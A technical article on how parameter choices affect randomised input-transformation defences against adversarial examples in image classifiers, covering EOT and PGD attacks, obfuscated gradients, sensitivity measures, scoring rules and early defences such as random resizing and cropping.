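# How parameter settings affect randomised input-transformation defences against adversarial examples

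## Randomised input transformations and their parameters

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or unwanted output. One family of defences randomly alters the input again each time the model runs, for example by rotating an image by a random angle, deleting some of its pixels or adding noise. An attacker tunes a perturbation to one exact input, so the perturbation may fail if the model never receives that input. Every defence of this kind has parameters, such as how far to rotate, how many pixels to delete or how much noise to add, and whoever deploys it has to choose their values. A poor choice can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, protection against adversarial examples, or both.

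Inception V3, one example of a target, is a neural network that sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection and gets 78.0% of test photographs right. Its input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and its output is a score for every category. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. Inception V3 classified 82 of the photographs as a rifle and 2 as a turtle. It classified an unaltered print as a turtle every time.

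Attacks on digital images usually have a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Without one, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. A common rule lets the attacker change each channel value of each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and 256 brightness levels per channel, no value changes by more than eight levels. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat images that differ this little as visually identical. Other studies limit the combined size of all the changes instead, so readers need to know which rule a study uses to interpret its $\epsilon$.

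What the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, the defence and its parameters, and everything else except the random draws that the defence will make at test time. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which show how the model's error responds to a small change in each pixel. A query-based attacker can only submit chosen inputs and read the answers. With enough answers, this attacker can still estimate the gradient, and the software library in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes a routine for doing so. Randomness adds noise to every answer, which hurts an attacker who can make only a few queries. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues identify this as the setting where random defences do make attacks harder. They found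 no evidence that the defences work against white-box attackers, apart from Gaussian-noise methods that certify a prediction mathematically.

### One defended prediction

Write $f$ for the undefended classifier, $x$ for the input and $t$ for the transformation. The defended classifier is

$$f(t(x;\theta)), \qquad \theta \sim p(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for everything the defence decides at random. The parameters determine the distribution $p$, and the defence draws a new $\theta$ from it on every run. In a rotation defence the parameter might be a maximum of 30 degrees, while $\theta$ is the angle that happened to come up this time, say 12 degrees to the left. A full prediction then goes like this:

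1. Draw $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$ independently from $p(\theta)$.
2. Apply each draw to a fresh copy of the input.
3. Run the same network on all $n$ transformed copies.
4. Combine the $n$ outputs into one answer.

There are two usual ways to do the last step. A majority vote counts which label each copy received and returns the commonest. Averaging keeps the probabilities and returns the label with the highest mean:

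$$g_n(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma\big(f(t(x;\theta_i))\big),$$

where $\sigma$, the softmax function, turns the network's raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The two rules can disagree. Suppose three copies give "turtle" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, with the rest on "rifle". The vote goes to "rifle" by two to one, but the average favours "turtle" at 0.57.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) compared the rules on one model. Majority voting gave poor clean accuracy (the share of unaltered inputs that the defended model classifies correctly). Averaging the raw scores, without the softmax, gave poor accuracy under attack. Averaging the probabilities was the best compromise, at least for that model.

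A defence can also abstain. The procedure in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) runs the network on $n$ noisy copies of the image and returns the most common class only if it appeared much more often than any other. The user sets a small number $\alpha$, which is the maximum probability of returning a class other than the most likely one under the full noise distribution. Abstaining creates a new weakness, because an attacker who can make the vote nearly even can force the system to abstain. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) extends the scheme by adding noise to the network's weights as well as to the image. Its certification step abstains unless a statistical lower bound on the top class's share of the vote exceeds one half.

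### Four kinds of parameter

The most familiar parameter is strength, such as the standard deviation of the noise, the largest rotation angle or the quality of a compressed image. If the strength is too low, the transformed image is nearly the original and the attacker can ignore the defence; if it is too high, the transformation removes detail that the network needs. There is some reason to expect protection between these extremes, because Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that an adversarial example generally needs a larger perturbation to survive a wider distribution of transformations. For example, it needs a smaller perturbation to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees than to survive rotation, translation and rescaling together. Since the budget limits the size of the perturbation, a wide enough distribution could make the attack fail, though it may well also remove detail that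 the classifier needs.

A probability or share sets how often the defence applies a transformation, or how much of the input it drops. The defence never applies the transformation at a probability of zero and always applies it at one, so at one the choice to apply it is no longer random, although its strength may still vary. Dropping very little of the input leaves the attacker's perturbation almost intact, while dropping nearly all of it leaves the network almost nothing to classify. Some papers report the share kept instead of the share dropped, so a high rate in one study can correspond to a low rate in another.

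Some defences chain several transformations, and the length of the chain, $S$, is a parameter too:

$$t(x;\theta) = t_S \circ t_{S-1} \circ \cdots \circ t_1(x).$$

A longer chain of transformations gives the attacker more combinations to handle, but it also compounds the damage to the image, because each transformation works on the output of the one before. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the chain's length. The best defence that Sitawarin and colleagues built for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, applies 14 of 18 transformation types in random order, which allows about 270 trillion arrangements even before counting the random strengths. This number is a poor guide to security because, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an image that stays adversarial over a moderate number of random choices will often stay adversarial over the rest. An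 attack using only ten draws per step cut the Imagenette defence's accuracy to 6%.

The number of draws $n$ affects only how consistent the defence's combined output is, not the transformed images. Suppose a defence for a two-class problem uses majority voting, and a single draw is right 60% of the time. Five draws raise the accuracy to 68%, and 101 draws to about 98%. If an attack lowers single-draw accuracy to 40%, five draws give 32% and 101 draws about 2%. Extra draws make the vote more likely to return the answer that a single draw gives most often, so they help on clean images and hurt once an attack makes a single draw wrong more than half the time.

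With too few draws, predictions vary between runs. If a single-draw prediction is wrong 10% of the time, an attacker who submits the same image 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one error. A prediction that combines $n$ draws takes $n$ runs of the network, and as $n$ grows the randomness averages out. In the limit the defended classifier is a fixed function of its input, as *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out for averaged scores. Sitawarin and colleagues used 20 draws per prediction, while Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, took a vote over 500.

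### How attacks get through the randomness

Most white-box tests use projected gradient descent (PGD), which improves an adversarial example in small steps. Let $L$ be the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier is about the true label $y$. Against an undefended model, each step is

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi\Big(x^i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^i), y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\Pi$ limits the total change to each value to at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, a pixel can reach this limit in four steps, and later steps correct the directions.

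Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. But their networks did not transform inputs at random. With a random defence, the gradient from one run is computed for one draw of $\theta$, and the next prediction uses another draw.

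Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging. The attacker aims to raise the expected loss over all draws, and because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, a sample of $m$ draws gives an estimate:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(f(t(x^i;\theta)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(f(t(x^i;\theta_j)), y\big).$$

The attacker replaces the single gradient in PGD with this average and takes fresh draws at every step. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues invented the method for physical objects such as the turtle and also applied it to 1,000 ImageNet images. On average, Inception V3 gave the altered image the attacker's chosen label under 96.4% of random rotations, rescalings, shifts, brightness changes and noise.

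Averaging over random draws helps an attacker choose the right direction to move each pixel. If brightening one pixel raises the loss under 60% of draws and lowers it by the same amount under the other 40%, an attacker who uses a single draw moves that pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. Averaging 101 draws cuts this to about 2%.

Averaging over several random draws within each step is not always necessary. Gao and colleagues tested a defence that rotates the image by up to 90 degrees either way, on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each attack used 50 gradient computations, either as 10 steps with 5 draws each (EOT) or as 50 steps with one draw each (plain PGD). Both attacks always succeeded when any wrong label counted, and both reached 99.0% when a particular wrong label was required. Plain PGD also averages over the random draws, but across steps. With the same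 number of gradient computations, EOT did better only against a more heavily randomised defence.

The strength of an EOT attack also depends on what the attacker averages. Standard EOT computes a loss for each random draw and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues instead averaged the network's raw scores over the draws and then computed a single loss, which gave steadier gradients and a stronger attack. Saying only that a defence was tested "with EOT" therefore leaves much about the attack unspecified.

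### Robustness that is only apparent

The usual measure of protection is adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. A high score alone does not show whether few adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget or whether the randomised defence's erratic gradients kept the attack from finding the ones that do.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attribute the second outcome to what they call obfuscated gradients. These arise from random draws, operations with no usable gradient, and very deep computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. The three researchers examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Attacks designed to overcome such gradients, including EOT, defeated six of the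 seven completely and the other partially.

This is a particular problem for sweeps, experiments that run a defence at many settings to see how its performance changes, because raising the noise level can also make the attacker's gradients more erratic. Sitawarin and colleagues cite a standard result that, after $T$ steps of optimisation with noisy gradients, the remaining error shrinks like $1/T + s/\sqrt{T}$, where $s$ bounds the spread of the gradients. If $s$ doubles, the attacker needs four times as many steps to bring the second term back to its original size. The result assumes a smooth, convex problem, which attacks on neural networks are not, so it is only a rough guide. Still, a sweep that gives the attack 40 steps at every setting may test the strong settings less severely than the mild ones. Adversarial accuracy could then rise with the noise level even if an attacker using enough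 steps could break every setting equally well.

Researchers have several checks for this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five warning signs:

- one-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- attacks without gradients beat attacks with them;
- an unlimited budget fails to give the attacker complete success;
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

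Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to using this list of signs as a sufficient test, since some cases of obfuscation do not fit it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* offers a more direct method, which is to fix the randomness at one draw, confirm that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restore the randomness. An attack that fails even when the randomness is fixed is probably faulty.

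Evaluation errors can also favour the attacker. Evaluators often judge an altered image with a single random draw, or with the 10 to 30 draws that the attack used. *Stochastic Security* argues that so few draws may misrepresent the averaged classifier, and that an attack should count as successful only after enough draws confirm it.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) questions whether randomness provides any protection at all. It converts random defences into deterministic versions and finds no loss of robustness in the defences studied. If this holds more widely, a noise level or dropping rate matters because of how it changes the image, and the unpredictability mostly makes the defence harder to test.

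### Changing a parameter before or after training

An operator can change $n$ at any time without modifying the network. Sitawarin and colleagues trained their final model with four draws per image and made predictions with 20. Strength, probability and chain length are also easy to change in the code, but the network may have been trained on images transformed at one setting. A network trained on mild noise may do badly on heavy noise because it was not trained on any, and that result would not show how heavy noise would perform with a network prepared for it.

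Sitawarin and colleagues therefore trained a new network for every combination of strengths and probabilities they tried. Each combination took almost an hour on one graphics processor, even with a fifth of the training images and a shortened schedule, and a search could include up to 160 combinations. Gao and colleagues used a pre-trained network unchanged for defences with little randomness, and trained it further on transformed images for defences with more.

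Retraining complicates any comparison because it pushes the network towards invariance, meaning that its prediction stays the same whatever the random draw. Invariance restores clean accuracy, but if $f(t(x;\theta))$ always gives the same label as $f(x)$, the attacker can ignore $t$ and attack $f$. Gao and colleagues prove for a simple case that protection falls as invariance rises. A sweep that retrains at each setting shows what a builder could get by committing to that setting from the start, whereas a sweep on one frozen network shows what an operator gets by adjusting a system already in service. The two curves may have different shapes.

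## Measuring sensitivity to parameter settings

A sweep gives a curve for each defence, and comparing two defences usually means reducing their curves to a few numbers. Let $H$ be the settings in the sweep, $R(h)$ the adversarial accuracy at setting $h$, and $C(h)$ the clean accuracy there. Five measures are useful:

- the range, $\max_h R(h) - \min_h R(h)$, which is the gap between the best and worst settings;
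- the worst case, $\min_h R(h)$;
- the mean, $\sum_h w(h)R(h)$, which is the expected score if the operator uses setting $h$ with probability $w(h)$;
- the regret, $R(h^*) - R(h)$, which is what the operator loses by using $h$ instead of $h^*$, the best setting in the sweep;
- the acceptable share, which is the fraction of settings where $C(h) \ge c_0$ and $R(h) \ge r_0$, for two floors that the operator picks.

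The largest regret in a sweep equals the range, and the average regret equals the best score minus the mean if both averages use the same weights. Range and regret do not measure the level of protection, so a defence that scores zero at every setting has zero range and zero regret. The mean depends on how the settings are weighted. Equal weights are the obvious default, but they make the mean depend on how the settings are spaced. Noise levels of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 put half the weight at or below 0.2, while levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 put only a quarter there.

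### An invented comparison

Suppose a researcher sweeps two defences over five settings each and gets these percentages:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, adversarial accuracy | 10 | 35 | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| A, clean accuracy | 92 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 70 |
| B, adversarial accuracy | 38 | 40 | 42 | 41 | 39 |
| B, clean accuracy | 88 | 87 | 86 | 84 | 82 |

A has the better peak (60 against 42). B has the better mean (40 against 28 with equal weights), the better worst case (38 against 5) and a much smaller range (4 against 55). Which defence has the larger share of acceptable settings depends on the accuracy required. With floors of 85% clean and 30% adversarial accuracy, two of A's settings and three of B's pass. If the operator needs 50% adversarial accuracy, one of A's settings passes and none of B's do.

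Which defence is better on average depends on how likely the operator is to find the best setting. Let that probability be $p$ for both defences, and suppose a wrong choice is equally likely to be any of the other four settings. A's wrong settings average 20 and B's average 39.5, so A wins when

$$60p + 20(1-p) > 42p + 39.5(1-p),$$

which means $p > 0.52$. A blind guess among five settings has $p = 0.2$, so an operator who can't test anything should take B. But wrong choices are probably not spread so evenly. If the operator's mistakes always land next to the best setting, A's wrong settings average 32.5 and B's average 40.5, and A needs only $p > 0.31$.

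The ranking also depends on the range of settings tested. If the researcher had left out the two end settings and tested only 2, 3 and 4, A's mean would be 41.7 and B's would be 41, putting A ahead.

Published sweeps sometimes give little explanation for the range of values tested. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) presents a defence that replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the image. It reports a linear search over "a small range" of three parameters. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also tunes three parameters, for a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model. It plots the results and names the best values but gives no reason for the range.

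A sweep over a badly chosen range can miss the best setting. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows a sensitivity curve that may have missed the best performance. If the highest score is at the end of the sweep, the researcher should extend the sweep before calculating any regret. Comparing two defences is harder, because five rotation angles and five dropping rates have no common unit. One fair rule is to start each sweep where the defence does nothing and increase the parameter until clean accuracy falls below a floor that is fixed in advance and the same for both defences.

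### No measure is standard

There seems to be no agreed measure of sensitivity for randomised defences. The closest thing to a formal proposal comes from reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, write that their own field has no agreed standard either, and they define

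$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \max_{h} \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_{h} \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \Gamma(e,h).$$

$E$ is a set of environments (tasks for the program to learn). $\Gamma$ is the score in each environment, rescaled so that the 5th percentile of observed performance becomes zero and the 95th becomes one. The first term is the average score with settings tuned separately for each environment. The second is the average score of the best single setting, so $\Phi$ is the average score lost by using one setting everywhere.

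They applied this to variants of PPO, a common learning algorithm, in more than 4.3 million runs. The variants that raised the tuned score also raised $\Phi$, although one argument for them is that they make tuning easier. A benchmark that reports only tuned scores would have shown the gain but not the greater dependence on tuning.

Replacing environments with datasets gives a usable measure for defences, but it has a narrower scope than the five measures above. If defence A peaked at setting 3 on every dataset, $\Phi$ would be zero, even though its accuracy collapses at settings 1 and 5. Adkins and colleagues would count A as insensitive because one fixed setting works on every dataset, but that is little help to an operator who doesn't know which setting it is.

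Replacing environments with attacks works less well, because the operator has to choose a setting before knowing which attack is coming. Suppose setting 2 scores 35 against one attack and 50 against another, while setting 3 scores 60 and 20. Tuning for each attack gives an average of 55 and the best single setting averages 42.5, so $\Phi$ is 12.5 points, but the operator can't tune for each attack. The settings should instead be compared by their scores against an attacker who can pick the more effective attack, which are 35 for setting 2 and 20 for setting 3.

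*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* notes that the best setting for one attack may not be the best for another, because different attacks minimise different measures of the change to the image, but its evaluation uses one setting against all of them. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) finds such a conflict in parameters that control training. A higher learning rate (the size of each training update) improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28% but reduced robustness to transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made on a different model. The study then searches for settings that do well against both types of attack.

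*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that if a defence has a constant that supposedly makes attacks harder, its designers should set the constant badly and show that the model becomes vulnerable. This mainly checks that the attack works. If an attack fails even with the defence at zero strength, its results at other settings reveal little, so every sweep should include that point.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), the field's best-known leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy, the fraction of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. It excludes randomised classifiers because their answers can vary between runs, so robust accuracy has to be defined differently for them. *RobustBench* also states that no standard evaluation works reliably across such defences.

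*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) scores nine defences by their improvement over an undefended model. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25%. The paper also mentions earlier work whose score balances clean accuracy against security. It varies the amount of training data the attacker has from 1% to 100%, which measures sensitivity to the attacker's resources, not to the defence's settings.

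### What a valid sweep needs

All these measures depend on the attack used to get $R(h)$. Attacks have parameters too, and an attack tuned for one setting of the defence may be badly tuned for another. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) tested how much an attack's tuning matters on a range of models. For the C&W (Carlini and Wagner) attack, a gradient method, changing the learning rate tenfold from its best value worsened performance by almost 50%, and larger errors made the attack fail completely. PGD was less sensitive but still became much weaker when the learning rate was too small.

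Sitawarin and colleagues ran into this problem with random transformations. Momentum, which carries part of each attack step into the next, helped their attack considerably, but the best amount changed with the number and types of transformations. They replaced the single amount with a method that combines six. Tuning the momentum on a mild version of the defence and keeping it fixed would have meant testing the stronger versions with a weaker attack.

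Re-tuning may mean changing the attack itself, not only its parameters. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) first looks for reasons why a defence might still be vulnerable, then builds an attack around them. Those reasons may differ between mild and heavy noise. A researcher can run several attacks at each setting and also reuse the adversarial examples made at neighbouring settings, which takes little extra computation. If the reused examples reduce accuracy at a setting to 30%, the true adversarial accuracy there is at most 30%, even if the attack tuned for that setting was less effective.

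The attack also has to run long enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting success against the number of steps until the curve levels off, then doubling the steps to check that success doesn't rise. It notes that white-box attacks on common image benchmarks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though some have needed a million. Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off.

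Even a plateau can mislead, as their measurements on Imagenette show. These are the adversarial accuracies for standard EOT and for a stronger attack, which combines their raw-score averaging with extra weight on gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections:

| Attack | 50 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 10 draws | 800 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 5 draws | 200 steps, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
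| Standard EOT | 82% | 73% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| Stronger attack | 80% | 64% | 52% | 67% | 60% |

Standard EOT barely improved between 200 and 800 steps, and extra draws didn't help either. A researcher who applied the doubling test to EOT alone might have concluded that the defence kept about 70% accuracy. Under the stronger attack, accuracy was already 20 points lower at 800 steps and still falling. A plateau therefore shows only that one attack has stopped improving, so the test is worth running on the best attack available.

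A sensitivity study should report clean accuracy alongside adversarial accuracy at every setting. Pei and colleagues give figures for DiffPure, an earlier defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it, with a parameter $t^*$ that sets the amount of noise. On ImageNet, raising $t^*$ from 0.2 to 0.4 barely changed adversarial accuracy (40.6% to 41.7%) but lowered clean accuracy from 74.0% to 61.7%. *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019) uses both measures in its search for settings, maximising robustness while keeping the loss of clean accuracy within a fixed limit.

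Chance alone can make a stable defence look sensitive. Suppose the true adversarial accuracy is 40% at all five settings and the researcher tests each setting on a different 200 images. On average, the highest measured accuracy will be about 4 points too high and the lowest about 4 points too low, giving a range of about 8 points when the true range is zero. With samples that small, Defence B's range of 4 points would not be evidence of sensitivity. Testing every setting on the same images removes part of this error, because every setting then faces the same hard images.

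Repeated runs help, but an interval computed from them reflects only what varied between the runs. Sitawarin and colleagues generated each adversarial example once, evaluated it 10 times with different random seeds, and reported 95% intervals. These intervals reflect the defence's randomness, but not randomness in the attack or in training the network. Pei and colleagues reported the mean and standard deviation of three runs on a fixed set of 512 images. That standard deviation doesn't reflect the choice of images, which at 50% accuracy contributes about ±4 percentage points to a 95% interval.

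Adkins and colleagues used far more runs (200). They also put intervals around the sensitivity measure itself by bootstrapping, or resampling the results many times and recalculating the measure each time. Evaluations of defences need such intervals too, because a range or a regret has its own error. Stronger defence settings may also need more runs. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, the variance of the accuracy grew as the defence replaced more pixels and drew the replacements from a wider area.

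Researchers should choose a setting on one set of data and report its score on another. Otherwise the reported score tends to be too high, because the chosen setting may have done well on that data partly by chance. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* tuned its settings on 300 ImageNet images that it kept out of the final test. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned on part of the training data, with 200 images per trial, and reported results on 1,000 test images.

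Tuning on separate data doesn't correct for a weak attack. To save time, Sitawarin and colleagues tuned with only 100 attack steps and 10 draws per step, far fewer than the attack needs to reach its plateau. Such a search may favour settings that slow the attack down over settings that are hard to break. The strong final attack fairly evaluates the chosen setting, but we can't know whether a rejected setting would have done better, or measure the regret from choosing with a weak attack, without running the strong attack on the rejected settings too.

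### Why one-parameter sweeps miss interactions

Many sweeps vary one parameter and hold the rest fixed. Suppose a defence has a noise level and a dropping rate, each either low or high, and its adversarial accuracy is 40% with both low, 30% with only one of them high, and 55% with both high. A researcher who starts with both low and tries raising each one separately will see accuracy fall both times and keep both low, which is 15 points below the best setting.

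Robustness can also vary irregularly with parameter settings in practice. Duesterwald and colleagues studied adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples and needs no random transformation. They found that robustness varied in a surprisingly complex way across a few important parameters, and concluded that no single setting works well everywhere. Random defences may behave differently, but we shouldn't assume that robustness varies in a simple way when a defence has several parameters.

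The number of settings in a joint sweep grows quickly with the number of parameters. Five values for each of three parameters make 125 settings. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned up to 33 parameters, for which the same grid would have about $10^{23}$ settings. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting to try. To study the effect of the number of transformations, they ran a new search for each number. More transformations generally raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy. These results compare the best settings found for each number of transformations, so they don't show what happens if an operator adds transformations and leaves the other parameters unchanged.

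Pei and colleagues swept one parameter alone and the other two together. This can reveal an interaction between those two, but not between either of them and the first.

Random sampling is often a better use of the same budget when the goal is to measure sensitivity. A researcher who draws 100 settings at random from a stated distribution can estimate the share of settings that are acceptable to within about 10 percentage points, however many parameters there are. The same sample can be used to estimate the mean, but it's much less reliable for the best and worst cases, which may occupy a tiny part of the space. Bayesian optimisation concentrates on promising regions, so the plain average of its results will usually be too high.

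Adkins and colleagues object that random sampling doesn't reflect how people tune parameters. This is a fair reason to state the distribution and perhaps centre it on settings an operator would plausibly try. They also propose counting how many parameters must be tuned to get close to peak performance. Two defences with ten parameters each may have the same mean, but one that needs careful tuning of a single parameter is much easier to deploy than one that needs all ten tuned.

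### Scoring a random defence

A random defence's predictions vary between runs, so let $q(x')$ be the probability that a single prediction on the altered input $x'$ is correct. Average scoring takes the mean of $q(x')$ over the test inputs. Any-failure scoring runs the defence $k$ times on each input and counts the input as broken if any prediction is wrong, so with independent draws the score is the mean of $q(x')^k$.

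Average scoring and any-failure scoring can give very different results. Suppose one defence classifies every adversarial example correctly half the time, while another is always right on half of the examples and always wrong on the rest. Both get 50% under average scoring. Under any-failure scoring with 10 runs, where a single wrong run counts as a failure, the first gets about 0.1% and the second gets 50%. The choice of rule can also reverse the ranking of two noise levels. Average scoring is appropriate when an attacker gets one attempt, and any-failure scoring when the attacker can keep trying.

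Sitawarin and colleagues used average scoring, but they also compared it with a stricter rule when they ran AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, against their Imagenette defence. Accuracy was 85% under average scoring and 77% when a single misclassification at any point in the process counted as a failure. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 6% under average scoring, so both AutoAttack figures greatly overstate the defence's robustness. The quality of the attack mattered much more here than the scoring rule.

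The attack should match the scoring rule. AutoAttack usually stops working on an input as soon as the model misclassifies it, which is reasonable for a deterministic model. Against a random defence, the misclassification may occur on only one draw, leaving an example that usually fails. Under average scoring, the attacker should continue until the example fools the model on most draws. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that the best attack for any-failure scoring would be very different, because the attacker would care much less about the average, but they do not study that case.

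Averaging over a defence's draws differs from averaging over attacks, because the draws are random but the attacker chooses the attack. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, faults a comparison of defences for reporting average-case robustness, and Croce and colleagues repeat the objection. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends finding the most damaging attack for each input and then averaging over inputs.

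This recommendation is easy to misapply to a random defence. If the researcher judges each of four attacks with a single draw and counts an input as broken when any of them succeeds, the defence has to survive all four draws, which turns average scoring into any-failure scoring. It is safer to estimate $q(x')$ for each attack from many fresh draws, take the lowest value for each input, and then average over the inputs. The researcher should still pick the worst attack with one set of draws and score it with another, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low.

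### Which inputs count

Studies also differ in whether they include inputs that the model misclassifies before any attack, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes. Croce and colleagues include these inputs and count them as failures, while others exclude them.

For a deterministic model the two scores are closely related. If $C$ is clean accuracy and $s$ is the attack success rate among inputs first classified correctly, adversarial accuracy over all inputs is

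$$R = C(1-s).$$

Adversarial accuracy can be measured over all test images or only over those classified correctly before the attack, and the two scores can move in opposite directions as a parameter changes. Suppose a mild setting classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack causes 400 of those to be misclassified. Adversarial accuracy is then 40% over all images and 50% over those classified correctly before the attack. If a stronger setting classifies 600 correctly and the attack causes 240 of those to be misclassified, the scores are 36% and 60%. The second score is higher for the stronger setting, even though that setting classifies fewer images correctly both before and after the attack.

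In the extreme case, a defence destroys the image and always answers "turtle". The only images it classifies correctly before the attack are turtles, and no attack can change its answer, so its score over these first-correct images is 100%. With ten equally common classes, its score over all images is 10%. Heavy noise and high dropping rates push a defence towards this extreme, so the first-correct score is least trustworthy at the strongest settings. It is still useful for separating the damage done by the attack from the damage done by the defence, as long as clean accuracy is reported next to it.

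Randomness also affects which images are eligible. An image that the defence classifies correctly half the time will be eligible in about half the runs, so two evaluations of the same setting can use different sets of images. Counting all inputs avoids this problem. Researchers who prefer the first-correct score can fix the eligible set in advance and report the rule they used. For example, they could include every image that the defence classifies correctly on more than half of 100 draws.

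## Random resizing, cropping and activation dropout

Three early defences show how designers first chose such parameters. One resizes and pads the image at random, one classifies random crops of it, and one randomly drops activations, the numbers that a network's layers pass to each other. Dropping activations isn't an input transformation, but it is a useful comparison because it has a dropping rate and works on a network that is already trained. Attackers have broken all three defences, although in one case they initially set the defence's parameter wrongly.

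### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, placed two random steps in front of an existing ImageNet network. The first resizes a 299-by-299 image to $r$ by $r$, where $r$ is a random whole number from 299 to 330. The second puts the result at a random position on a 331-by-331 canvas and fills the gaps with zeros. An image of side $r$ fits in $(332-r)^2$ positions, so each image has

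$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(332-r)^2 = 12{,}528$$

possible outputs.

The main parameter is the range of $r$. The default range is narrow, enlarging images by at most about 10%. The test used 5,000 images that four networks all classify correctly without the defence. With the defence, clean accuracy was between 97.3% and 99.3%, depending on the network. These figures include errors the defence introduces but not any it might correct, because the test left out images that the networks originally got wrong. Xie and colleagues warn that a much wider range would significantly reduce clean accuracy, but they give no figures for this.

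They changed the range once, for a public contest with 107 defence teams. To raise accuracy, they narrowed it to 310–330, averaged 30 draws per image and flipped the image on half of the draws. The narrower range cut the number of resized and padded outputs from 12,528 to 3,794. On top of an adversarially trained network, the defence scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for an adversarially trained network alone, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) lists it in second place. Because they made all three changes at once, we can't tell from the score whether the narrower range helped. The score is also an average over 156 attacks, so it is a poor guide to how the defence performs against the most damaging one.

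Two smaller tests come closer to measuring the effect of strength. In the first, Xie and colleagues placed a 330-by-330 image on a 331-by-331 canvas, which allows four positions, and ran the C&W attack on Inception V3 using three of them. Accuracy fell to 0.8% in those three positions but was still 70.2% in the fourth. In the second test, the defence enlarged the image by a single pixel, and the attacker did not take the defence into account. Accuracy was 97.8%, about the same as the 96.9% that the full range gave against the same kind of attacker.

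If one pixel of variation protects as well as the full range, the attack was probably fragile. C&W looks for a small change that only just fools the network, so almost any disturbance can undo it. Optimising the attack over more outputs made it much stronger. Accuracy under C&W was 97.4% when the attacker used one fixed output and 62.9% with 21, though the second test covered only 500 of the images. Xie and colleagues did not try all 12,528 possible outputs because they considered it computationally impossible.

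### Random cropping and rescaling

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested a defence that takes 30 random 90-by-90-pixel crops from a 224-by-224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the predictions. Each crop covers 16% of the image. The researchers kept the crop size and the number of crops fixed in every experiment, so the paper does not test how either affects the defence.

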